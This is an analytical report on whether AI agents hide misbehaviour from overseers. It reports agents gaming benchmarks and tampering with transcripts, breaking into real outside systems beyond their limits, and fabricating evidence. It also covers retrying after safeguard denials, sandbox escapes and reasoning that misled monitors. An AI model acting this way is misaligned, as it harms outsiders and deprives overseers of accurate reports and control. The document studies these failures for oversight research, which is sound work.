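There is only weak evidence that the new board was a reaction to losing the earlier one, although the sequence resembles an attacker moving to new accounts after a ban. In the reconstruction by Wijk and colleagues, the agent that started the main board was looking for a way to cheat, discovered that it could create folders and realised only hours later that other agents might read the folder names. It doesn't appear to have been trying to replace the earlier board. OpenAI suggests that the two boards are connected through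 training, because it trained the research model while the earlier board existed and, in rare cases, this reinforced the use of improvised channels. If that is right, erasing the notes didn't remove the model's tendency to build such boards.

The agents soon learned to calculate correct flags without exploiting anything, and they could have submitted these for full marks. But after reading the benchmark's research paper, they expected an automated scorer to inspect their transcripts and reject such flags. OpenAI used no such scorer, but the agents spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked.

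At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and the agents developed a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. About 7% of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained entries altered this way. All the altered entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and preparing them left traces in the same transcript. The agents also wanted to remove evidence that they had already seen a calculated flag, but the investigators found no case in which this worked.

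OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered entries in the transcripts it gave the investigators. OpenAI may have meant a different copy of the records, or that the tests misled nobody. Either way, the 7% is the share of agents that tried out a technique, whether or not they deceived an overseer. Subtler alterations could also have gone unnoticed. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the transcripts, and they acknowledge that it might have misled them.

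The agents planned this concealment in advance, since no detection had prompted it. In the cases the investigators saw, whenever an agent gave a reason for tampering, it was to fool the automated scorer, not people. The agents discussed the plan openly in their reasoning, although a scorer with access to the full transcript could have read that too. Hochberg (2026) therefore points out in *Fixed or just hidden?* that the incident does not show that training against a monitor had selected for concealment.

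People at OpenAI also overlooked warning signs that the agents had not hidden. One team saw activity on the first message board in late May. On 27 June, a security tool reported suspicious scanning, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents that were using a message board. On-call staff advised that the test could continue. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents wrote so openly about cheating.

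### Attacks without a cover-up

Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and on 30 July it disclosed three incidents. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a practice system and retrieve a flag. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, whereas the models in these exercises had access because of a configuration error. They were told in their instructions that they had none.

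| Model | What it did to real outsiders | How it described the target | How the attack ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, then used a password or key leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database | Simulated | The session timed out while it was preparing another package |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, downloaded user records and deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
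| An unreleased research model | Broke into unrelated systems near its target on the network | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | It stopped by itself |

Anthropic found that Claude had never tried to conceal evidence of its actions, including in a fourth incident that the original search had missed. In that incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried eight times to abandon the exercise, but a faulty setup prevented it from stopping, and it broke into an outsider's machine. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incident as severe.

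Incentives may partly explain the contrast with OpenAI's agents. Those agents expected a scorer to disqualify them, while nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Claude expected anyone to object. An agent that thinks it is doing its job has no reason to hide what it did. That Claude hid nothing is therefore weak evidence about what the same models would do if they expected a check.

The finding also applies only to what Claude hid from Anthropic. Mythos 5 needed an email address to register with PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and after many failed attempts it used a disposable address from a provider that PyPI had not blocked. Mythos 5 got past another organization's controls, as AISI's agent had on GitHub, but Anthropic could read the whole effort in the transcript.

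An agent that leaves all the evidence in place can still tell its overseer less than it might. In one experiment, researchers paused the Mythos 5 transcript at various points and asked the model whether its actions might cause real harm. It acknowledged that they might in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note that operators would not read. Anthropic says the effect is not large, but takes it as a sign that the model suppresses such concerns when communicating with people.

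### Did the agents know that their targets were real?

OpenAI's agents mostly knew they were breaking the rules. Their instructions allowed them to exploit only the intended weakness, and Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as out of scope and unethical. They joined in because they thought it would help the group to cheat. Lu and Bengio quote one agent that acknowledged it was breaking the rules, then noted that its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

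The Claude incidents are harder to judge. Anthropic initially described them as closer to operational failures, saying Claude attacked real systems because it took them for part of a simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation, admitting it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. AISI faced the same problem, because Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted on GitHub as "personas".

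Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested how much the stated belief mattered. On a long task, an agent's software periodically condenses the history into a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers, who work at AISI, produced such a summary from the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the agent was on the real internet. They then did two things with each version:

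1. They let the model resume the task for up to 50 turns. Another AI system invented realistic results for its commands, so nothing reached the real internet.
2. They separately asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer more than half the time that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. (The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it.) When they added a section telling the model not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

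The prohibition stopped 22 of those 25 runs, whereas 16 pieces of information about the situation had stopped none. Mythos 5 responded far more to an instruction than to evidence of harm. With only 25 runs, the true rate of disobedience could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%. The prohibition was also in the summary, while rules about scope usually come from the user or the developer, so the model might obey it more often if it came from one of them.

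In Anthropic's experiments with the PyPI incident, even an instruction from the user could lose its effect. A message restating the limits of the exercise made Mythos 5 stop in 90% of re-runs when it came immediately before the model's next step, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, acknowledged that the company was real but wrongly assumed that the exercise gave it permission, and it made little effort to check. In re-runs, adding a registration record for a long-established business made almost no difference. Adding a notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of runs in which it touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%, mostly for reading, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero.

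The research model stopped when it recognised a real company, but that may have been luck. When Anthropic re-ran the transcript from that point, the model backed away within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs.

AISI found the gap between answers and actions in other models too. Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm a real person. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. The result depends on how the question is worded. When Järviniemi and colleagues just asked whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

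Such a gap doesn't prove that a model knew what it was doing at the time, because the question may have raised a concern the model hadn't considered. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the others, the model may not have thought about the consequences, which is closer to recklessness than to deceit.

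### A hundred simulated challenges

To find out whether the GitHub attack was a fluke, the same researchers built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Each specified a target the model was allowed to attack and began with a summary of failed attempts. They counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone else, such as the maintainer of unrelated software.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
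|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery, mainly because it met or expected practical obstacles. A more capable model with the same attitude might go ahead. The rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low because, before the test was over, most of its runs had reached the limit on how much text the model could handle.

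The low rates of the newer Claude models are encouraging but hard to interpret, because these models more often suspected they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of its runs. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might have behaved better with a real person at the other end, because in 89% of its runs it stated, correctly, that the results of its commands were fabricated.

Anthropic ran a similar simulation and got much higher rates for its newer models. It found severely harmful actions in 82% of runs with Mythos 5, 31% with Opus 5 and 33% with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic counted a wider range of actions, including faking an identity, and the AI system that ran its simulation tried to provoke misbehaviour. Both teams found Mythos 5 clearly the worst of the models they tested. But Opus 5's rate was 1% in one simulation and 31% in the other, so we can't infer much from either about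 how often the model would do such things in real work.

### Motivated reasoning

Järviniemi and colleagues attribute Mythos 5's insistence that real people were simulated to motivated reasoning, meaning that the model accepted this conclusion because it could then continue the task, not because the evidence supported it. For example, the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Mythos 5 took this as a sign that the exercise's designers had planted the maintainer, although many real programmers keep such files. It also used the circular argument that the maintainer had to be a legitimate target because the exercise had to have a solution and the other routes looked blocked.

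The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

Anthropic looked for the same bias in the PyPI incident. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly treated only 1% as signs of the real internet.

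This comparison may exaggerate the bias. The model in the incident had read instructions saying it had no internet access, and the copies had not. Anyone who trusts such instructions has a fair reason to doubt signs of internet access.

The change in the model's answers over time is better evidence. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, up to 88% of its answers to the researchers acknowledged a possible effect on real systems. Fewer than 200 steps later, the figure had dropped to about 15%, even though the model had seen more evidence by then that the internet was real. A growing commitment to the plan would explain this drop, whereas trust in the original instructions would not.

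Motivated reasoning is different from lying, and Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words gave some hints of unspoken doubt, but Anthropic treats these hints as inconclusive. The cause of the bias is also uncertain. AISI's researchers suspect that training favoured models whose conclusions help them to finish tasks. Anthropic found mild forms of the bias in its training records, but they did not become more common as training went on.

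### How the reasoning misled a monitor

A model's reasoning can mislead a monitor even without any intent to deceive. Anthropic ran transcripts of its incidents through a monitor that reads them after the event, and the monitor would probably have missed the PyPI attack. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's repeated statements that the environment was simulated made the attack look permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

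In the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 produced a false account of its situation as it worked, and the monitor accepted it, though nobody had written a story for the monitor. The effect was similar to that of the cover story in GTG-1002, where the operators told Claude that a break-in was a security test.

Removing the reasoning from every transcript would not solve the problem. In the research model's case, the monitor caught the break-in only because the model's reasoning identified the harm, which was not obvious from the commands and results alone.

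Anthropic also tested the safeguard behind Claude Code's "auto mode", which checks actions before they happen and notifies the agent when it denies one. The researchers re-ran parts of each incident to see what the model would do after a denial.

| Model | Result from the monitor that reads transcripts afterwards | Share of actions that auto mode would have denied | What the model did after a denial |
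|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Would probably have missed the incident | 66% | Often tried similar actions again |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Would have caught it | 55% | Generally stopped attacking the real company |
| The research model | Would have caught it, thanks to the model's own remarks | 7% | Rarely continued the attack |

Mythos 5's retries were the behavior in Anthropic's tests most like that of GTG-20006's agents, which rebuilt their malware after each detection. The difference is that no operator had asked Mythos 5 to get past a block. The changes it made between attempts were fairly simple, the safeguard usually blocked it again, and Anthropic saw no attempt to attack the safeguard. The researchers did not run enough of these tests to estimate how often the model would eventually have got through.

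## How often do agents conceal things in ordinary use?

The agents in the July 2026 incidents were taking hacking tests. Most agents do more routine work, such as fixing software or looking things up on websites. Researchers and AI developers have collected cases in which agents went against their users' wishes on many kinds of tasks, and in some cases the agent also tried to hide it. We can't tell from these collections how often this happens, because nobody has published the number of tasks that went normally.

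### METR's list of incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against the user's intention. METR compiled the list for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR adds cases as it finds them, but the list still had 44 in mid-June, before the July incidents involving OpenAI's agents.

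METR scores each incident on two scales, overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, such as by breaking out of a sandbox (a closed-off environment meant to contain it). Deception covers the steps the agent took to avoid detection or hide evidence, such as lying to users, erasing evidence or choosing methods less likely to get it caught (METR, 2026).

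Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Further up, it subverts routine security or monitoring, and in the highest tier it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then grades each incident within its tier, rating overreach by how hard it would be for a human to do the same thing and deception by how hard it would be to discover reliably. In seven of the incidents, Opus 4.7 was grading its own behaviour, although only within a tier.

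In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent both overreached and acted deceptively. In five, the agent took active steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. METR found no incident in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcript or other logs. It concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if somebody had applied it.

*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes three examples from METR's report:

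- An agent faked a screenshot of a web app and presented it as proof that it had finished the job.
- An agent that had accidentally seen the correct answer gave a wider margin of error than it needed, so that its result would not look suspiciously precise.
- An agent designed an attack program to delete itself after running, which would keep it from showing up in checks for altered files.

A user could discover the fake screenshot by trying to open the app. The padded margin of error is harder to detect because the answer looks reasonable and only the transcript shows that the agent had seen the solution. The self-deleting program would be gone from the disk, but the transcript would still contain the commands that created it.

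Of the 44 incidents, METR took 18 from its own tests of what models can do and 24 from public documents, and companies shared two anonymously. METR believes that most of the 24 public cases happened in real use, but the 18 from its own tests are not ordinary use. METR chose those 18 from more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating, keeping the ones that looked most interesting after a quick review. A case with a cover-up is more interesting than one without, so the figure of 25 out of 44 probably overstates how often a misbehaving agent also deceives.

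The public cases depend on what companies choose to publish. Twenty-one of the 24 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it issues with new models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. METR included only incidents that someone had described in enough detail, and Anthropic's system cards are unusually detailed, so the lack of cases from Google and Meta doesn't mean their agents behave better. METR also acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

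Selection bias also weakens the finding that no agent erased evidence of its actions, since an agent that succeeded would have left less to find. In July, OpenAI's agents did alter entries in their own transcripts, though the alterations investigators found were small, obvious tests.

### Incidents that users posted on X

Users notice things that companies don't publish. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched for such cases on X, formerly Twitter. The researchers work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank in London, and define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They narrowed the posts down in four steps:

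1. They collected about 3.4 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each mentioned AI, used a word suggesting either scheming or a strong reaction such as shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chat.
2. A cheap language model discarded the posts that were clearly irrelevant, which left 183,420.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 read these and gave each a score of up to 9. Of these posts, 895 scored at least 5.
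4. The researchers merged posts about the same event and arrived at 698 incidents.

Most of the 698 only just qualified, with 516 scoring exactly 5. That score means scheming seemed more likely than an innocent explanation, but the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or the post's credibility was in doubt. Only 30 scored 7 or more.

The total also doesn't measure concealment alone, because Shaffer Shane and colleagues included "scheming-related" incidents, in which the agent may have acted openly against the user's wishes. In their highest-scoring case, the only one to receive an 8, an agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. When the maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the change, the agent published a blog post shaming him. The agent was openly trying to pressure him into giving way, which is alarming but isn't concealment.

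Posts on X are weak evidence about any individual case because people can fake a screenshot, leave out the instruction that caused the behaviour or mistake an ordinary error for a lie. Links to shared chats are more reliable because users can't edit the conversation, but they only cover chatbots. The evidence for command-line agents is mostly screenshots. The researchers told the scoring model to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. They accept that some reports may still be false, and suggest contacting the people who posted them to check.

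The researchers tested the scoring on 52 posts. Opus 4.6's agreement with the consensus of two human reviewers was 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The two humans' agreement with each other was 0.70. This is a good result, but it slightly overstates Opus 4.6's agreement with reviewers, because the researchers chose that model as the best of nine on the same 52 posts. The test also shows only that the model judges a post much as a person would, and both could mistake a fake post for a real one.

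Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening grew by a factor of 1.7, and posts combining AI with a negative reaction grew by a factor of 1.3, so a general rise in complaints about AI does not explain all of the increase. The increase is also far too large to be due to chance.

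But neither comparison accounts for how much people used agents. If agents did five times as many tasks in the last month as in the first, incidents would have risen about fivefold even if agents behaved no worse. New agents could also have attracted users who were more likely to post screenshots. The study is good evidence that more incidents were becoming public, but much weaker evidence that a typical task had become riskier.

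The method is better at finding overreach than concealment. Users will probably notice if an agent deletes a folder, and may post about it, but they have nothing to post if they believe an agent's false report. Even if all 698 incidents were genuine, they would not include the lies that users never discovered.

### Workarounds on real websites

A developer can search its own records and doesn't need to wait for users to complain. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes what Claude had done on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic sorted the cases into four groups:

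- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get past limits in the tool that fetches web pages for Claude

In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judges that the cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the July attacks.

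These are mainly examples of overreach. The shortened links come closest to concealment, because a short link gives a page a second address. If the tool's limits applied to particular addresses, using a short link was obfuscation. But Anthropic could still read the request in the transcript.

The best-known case involved a lie. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an automated test in which it had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and included a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. Haiku wrote that it might have seen someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description.

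Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. Haiku may therefore have stayed within the letter of its instructions. Its tip would have misled the police if they had not marked it as spam, but Haiku was not trying to mislead Anthropic.

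The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The delay doesn't mean Haiku hid anything, because an action can go unnoticed for months if nobody reads the transcript. Anthropic's response suggests that it also saw the problem as a failure of monitoring rather than concealment. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour.

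### Rates from tests

Tests can give a rate because the tester knows how many times the agent ran. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, and *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that it was less likely to escape from sandboxes in controlled tests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives the figures. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and counted how often each model used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

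The drop from 39% to about 3% is large, but Anthropic would need roughly 120,000 scenarios per model to reliably distinguish the difference between 3.3% and 3.1% from chance. The newer models may also have behaved well partly because they suspected a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that in 43% of Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, and 36% of those of Opus 5.5, the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a choice it made. These audits are separate from the sandbox test, and cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

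The sandbox figures measure only overreach. An agent that uses a password from outside the sandbox counts the same whether or not it mentions doing so in its final report.

Figures for cheating have the same limitation. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that 16% of successful runs on METR's hardest tasks involved cheating. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model AISI checked tried to cheat in some of the hacking tests, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking a system outside the test's scope. AISI used an AI monitor to find the attempts and treats the results as minimum estimates, because the monitor may have missed some.

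AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. These answers are closer to evidence of concealment, but a model that misunderstood the rules would give the same ones. AISI therefore uses "cheating" without implying that the model meant to deceive.

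### What would a rate per task require?

For an agent to overreach and hide it during an ordinary task, it first needs an opportunity, such as a password it can reach but should not use. It then has to take the opportunity, and finally conceal what it did. The share of tasks with concealed overreach is the product of three numbers:

share of tasks with an opportunity × share of opportunities taken × share of those concealed

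The sandbox test estimates how often agents overreach when they have the opportunity, but only for one kind of overreach in one artificial setting. METR's list is an unreliable guide to how much overreach agents conceal, because METR prefers interesting cases. Nobody has published how often opportunities to overreach arise, which can matter more than the choice of model. The next table shows the expected number of concealed cases in a million tasks, based on the sandbox results and two invented values: the frequency of opportunities and the share of overreach that agents conceal, which is set at half.

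| Tasks with an opportunity | Mythos 5 (takes 39%) | Mythos 5.2 (takes 3.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,950 | 155 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 20 | about 2 |

With these numbers, Mythos 5.2 in a carelessly secured company would conceal overreach about eight times as often as Mythos 5 in a well-secured one.

Estimating how often agents misbehave requires a suitable total to divide by. The three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July come to one in 47,000 of the transcripts it had searched by then. With the fourth break-in and the 481 million transcripts of the later search, the rate is one in 120 million. The rate fell because far more transcripts were counted, not because Claude behaved differently. The larger total included training runs and the logs of subagents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its work, so many of the transcripts were not separate tasks. Claude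 also reviewed only the 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, so the search would have missed an agent that lied about a spreadsheet without going online. Anthropic's finding that Claude concealed nothing therefore applies to the four incidents, not to all 481 million transcripts.

The nearest thing to a rate of concealment comes from Anthropic's monitoring of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, which summarises the model's system card, reports that the monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002% of completions and attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01%. A completion is a single response from the model, and an agent may need many for one task. If a task takes 100 completions, up to one task in 5,000 could involve dishonesty. The true figure would be lower if the dishonest responses were concentrated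 in a few tasks, and higher if the monitor missed many of them.

Measuring the rate properly would require a random sample of agents' tasks from a set period, with the same check for concealment applied to every transcript. The developer would also have to plant known cases to measure how many the check misses. The sample would have to be large, because finding no concealment in 3,000 tasks would still be compatible with a rate of one in 1,000, and ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tasks with no cases. AI monitors make samples of this size feasible. Google DeepMind's prototype has already reviewed a million coding tasks.

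It would also be useful to publish a separate rate for tasks in which the agent ran into an obstacle, such as a blocked command or a missing permission. An agent that never meets an obstacle has little to hide, so a developer could lower the rate per task just by giving its agents easier work.

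## Where does misuse fail as evidence about misaligned agents?

Nobody has measured how often agents hide things from the people responsible for them. It is tempting to estimate the danger from misuse instead, because attackers' agents have evaded monitors many times. The inference has four premises:

1. Agents have evaded detection for attackers.
2. The skills they used would also help them against their own overseers.
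3. The overseers' monitors resemble the ones that attackers got past.
4. A misaligned agent would have motives like an attacker's and face similar pressures.

If all four premises were true, misaligned agents would escape notice about as often as attackers do. That conclusion is poorly supported, because overseers are in a different position from attackers' victims, and misaligned agents are in a different position from attackers. The premises about skill, taken alone, lead only to the weaker conclusion that an agent could sometimes hide something from its overseer if it tried, which holds up well.

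### Skill

There is good evidence that agents have evaded detection on behalf of attackers. GTG-20006's agents rebuilt malware until security products stopped flagging it, and Claude wrote GTG-2002 a new traffic-relaying program that used none of the old program's code libraries.

A success like this sets a lower bound on skill. A failure doesn't show that an agent lacks the skill, because a clumsy operator, an older model or a refusal might have caused it. But the lower bound applies to the agent and its operator together. A person refined the saved instructions that GTG-20006's agents followed, and an agent evading its own overseer would have to work without that help.

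Tests can measure the agent's own share of the evasion more directly. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports from AISI's tests of new models that many of the properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. A Chinese news report on this work, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), describes an experiment in which researchers had models try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alert, compared with less than 15% for models AISI had tested earlier. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

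Some of these skills would clearly help an agent against its overseer. An agent that can work out what a scanner looks for can try to do the same with any other monitor. OpenAI's agents did something similar in July, when they read a benchmark's research paper to find out how a scorer might catch them.

But evading an overseer who reads the agent's reasoning differs from evading a scanner, because the agent has to plan without writing the plan down. Attackers' agents don't need to do this, since the operator is happy to read about the attack. Studying misuse alone therefore reveals nothing about how well agents can reason without writing anything down, or keep particular content out of the reasoning they do write. In AISI's tests, without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six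 minutes for the previous best. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers ask them to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

### Inclination

In a misuse case, it is the operator who wants to evade monitoring. An agent that rewrites a spy's malware to evade detection shows that it will follow such an instruction, at least when the operator disguises the purpose or the model fails to object. The case does not show whether the agent has a propensity to hide anything without being told to.

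AISI's sandbox test has the same limit, because the researchers asked for the escapes. The 45% also excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused. If the model refused equally often in every sandbox, 100 runs in the weakest one would produce 36 attempts and about 16 undetected escapes. Neither 45% nor 16% measures how often Mythos 5.2 would break out during ordinary work. The refusals don't show that it would stay inside, either, because a model that turns down a blunt request to escape might still leave a sandbox if that were the quickest way to finish a job.

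OpenAI tried to separate propensity to evade monitoring from capability when it tested GPT-6 Astra. *astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the model's system card on how much Astra's reasoning reveals about its misbehaviour. OpenAI measured this with and without giving the model an incentive to evade the monitor. The results without the incentive are closer to a measure of propensity, and those with it are closer to a measure of capability. On OpenAI's standard tests, Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information than that of earlier models, which makes Astra harder to monitor whether or not it is trying to hide anything.

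The best argument for treating misuse as evidence about how often agents would misbehave is that skill and inclination are partly linked. In AISI's hundred simulated hacking challenges, GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders more often than GPT-5.5 did, and Mythos 5 more often than Claude Opus 4.8. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because practical obstacles stop more capable models less often.

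Evidence that models are becoming more skilful helps predict future misbehaviour only for models that obstacles are holding back, and we can't tell from misuse cases which models those are. For example, two models might each attack outsiders in 10 of 100 tasks. In the other 90, one can't find a way in, while the other decides that an attack would be out of scope. If both become more skilful, the first may attack far more often, but the second should behave much as before.

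An agent may also take directions from other agents. Hochberg points out that the July agents adopted one another's goals, although nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face. If agents follow each other's suggestions as readily as they follow an attacker's, their obedience in misuse cases is some evidence about misalignment too.

### Access and visibility

An attacker first has to gain access to a system. GTG-20006 did this by compromising hotel Wi-Fi companies and tricking people into approving sign-ins, and each of these steps could leave traces. An agent that a company uses to work on its code already has a login, permission to change files and a reason to be in the system, so a defender who looks for sign-ins from unfamiliar places will find nothing odd about it.

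The invented five-stage intrusion from earlier, with an 80% risk of detection at each stage, goes unnoticed only 0.03% of the time. If an agent's valid access lets it skip the first three stages, it goes unnoticed 4% of the time, or 125 times as often. Misuse cases understate the danger from such an agent because much of what makes an attack detectable happens while the attacker is gaining access.

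The overseer, however, can see much more than an attacker's victim can. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on interviews with 25 experts, lists four things that overseers can inspect:

- the model's internal activations, which are the traces of its computation
- its chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes while it works
- its actions on the outside world
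- its communication with other agents

The victim of a break-in usually sees only the actions that touch its own machines, and the AI developer has to find the attacker's reasoning among the work of millions of honest customers.

*Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read a model's chain of thought did better in practical settings than monitors that see only its actions. Longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. The study also found today's leading models "generally—but not perfectly—monitorable".

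In a separate test, AISI gave models a history in which they had already reasoned about sabotaging a task. In 65% of the cases where Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, it reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as benign. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the figure was 5 to 8%. AISI does not know what causes the difference. An overseer who read the reasoning could have caught these cases, but a user who read only the result might well have been fooled.

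This advantage may not last. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored, 凤凰网科技 reports, and Google DeepMind has acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions. Jordan Taylor, who worked on AISI's studies, personally thinks that AIs that deliberately do bad things "can usually be caught" today, for example through their reasoning or because they admit it. But Taylor also thinks overseers may be playing on "easy-mode" compared with what is coming.

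In the invented example, a transcript monitor would have to catch more than 99% of what the other defences missed to cancel out the agent's head start. A monitor might catch that much if the agent writes its plans down, as OpenAI's agent did in July, but probably not if the agent plans silently. If nobody at a company reads the transcripts, the agent keeps its full head start.

### What happens after a catch

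When a developer bans an attacker, that attacker can open a new account and try again, and other attackers carry on. But misaligned copies of a single model share the same weights, so if the developer catches one copy hiding something, it has reason to suspect them all.

Developers have already acted on this kind of suspicion. After the three incidents it disclosed in July, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar ones. OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face attack. It paused the training of its most capable models again after an agent in training bypassed its sandbox's network restrictions on 20 September to contact an outside service.

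If 1,000 copies of a model each have an independent 1% chance of getting caught in a given week, the developer is almost certain to catch at least one and can then suspend the other 999. With 1,000 unrelated thieves, the same monitor would catch about ten and leave 990 free to continue. Misuse therefore overstates how long a misaligned model could keep going, provided that somebody recognises the first catch as a sign of misalignment. OpenAI's staff missed such an opportunity in June, when they let the test continue after an alert.

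The copies' similarity can also work against the developer. If the monitor is bad at detecting a particular trick, it may miss that trick in all 1,000 copies, so the chances in the example would be far from independent. Copies can also pass tricks on, as AISI's agents did when they left instructions for reusing their GitHub accounts. Hochberg adds that a monitor built from the same model as the agent may not recognise misbehaviour that the agent itself doesn't recognise.

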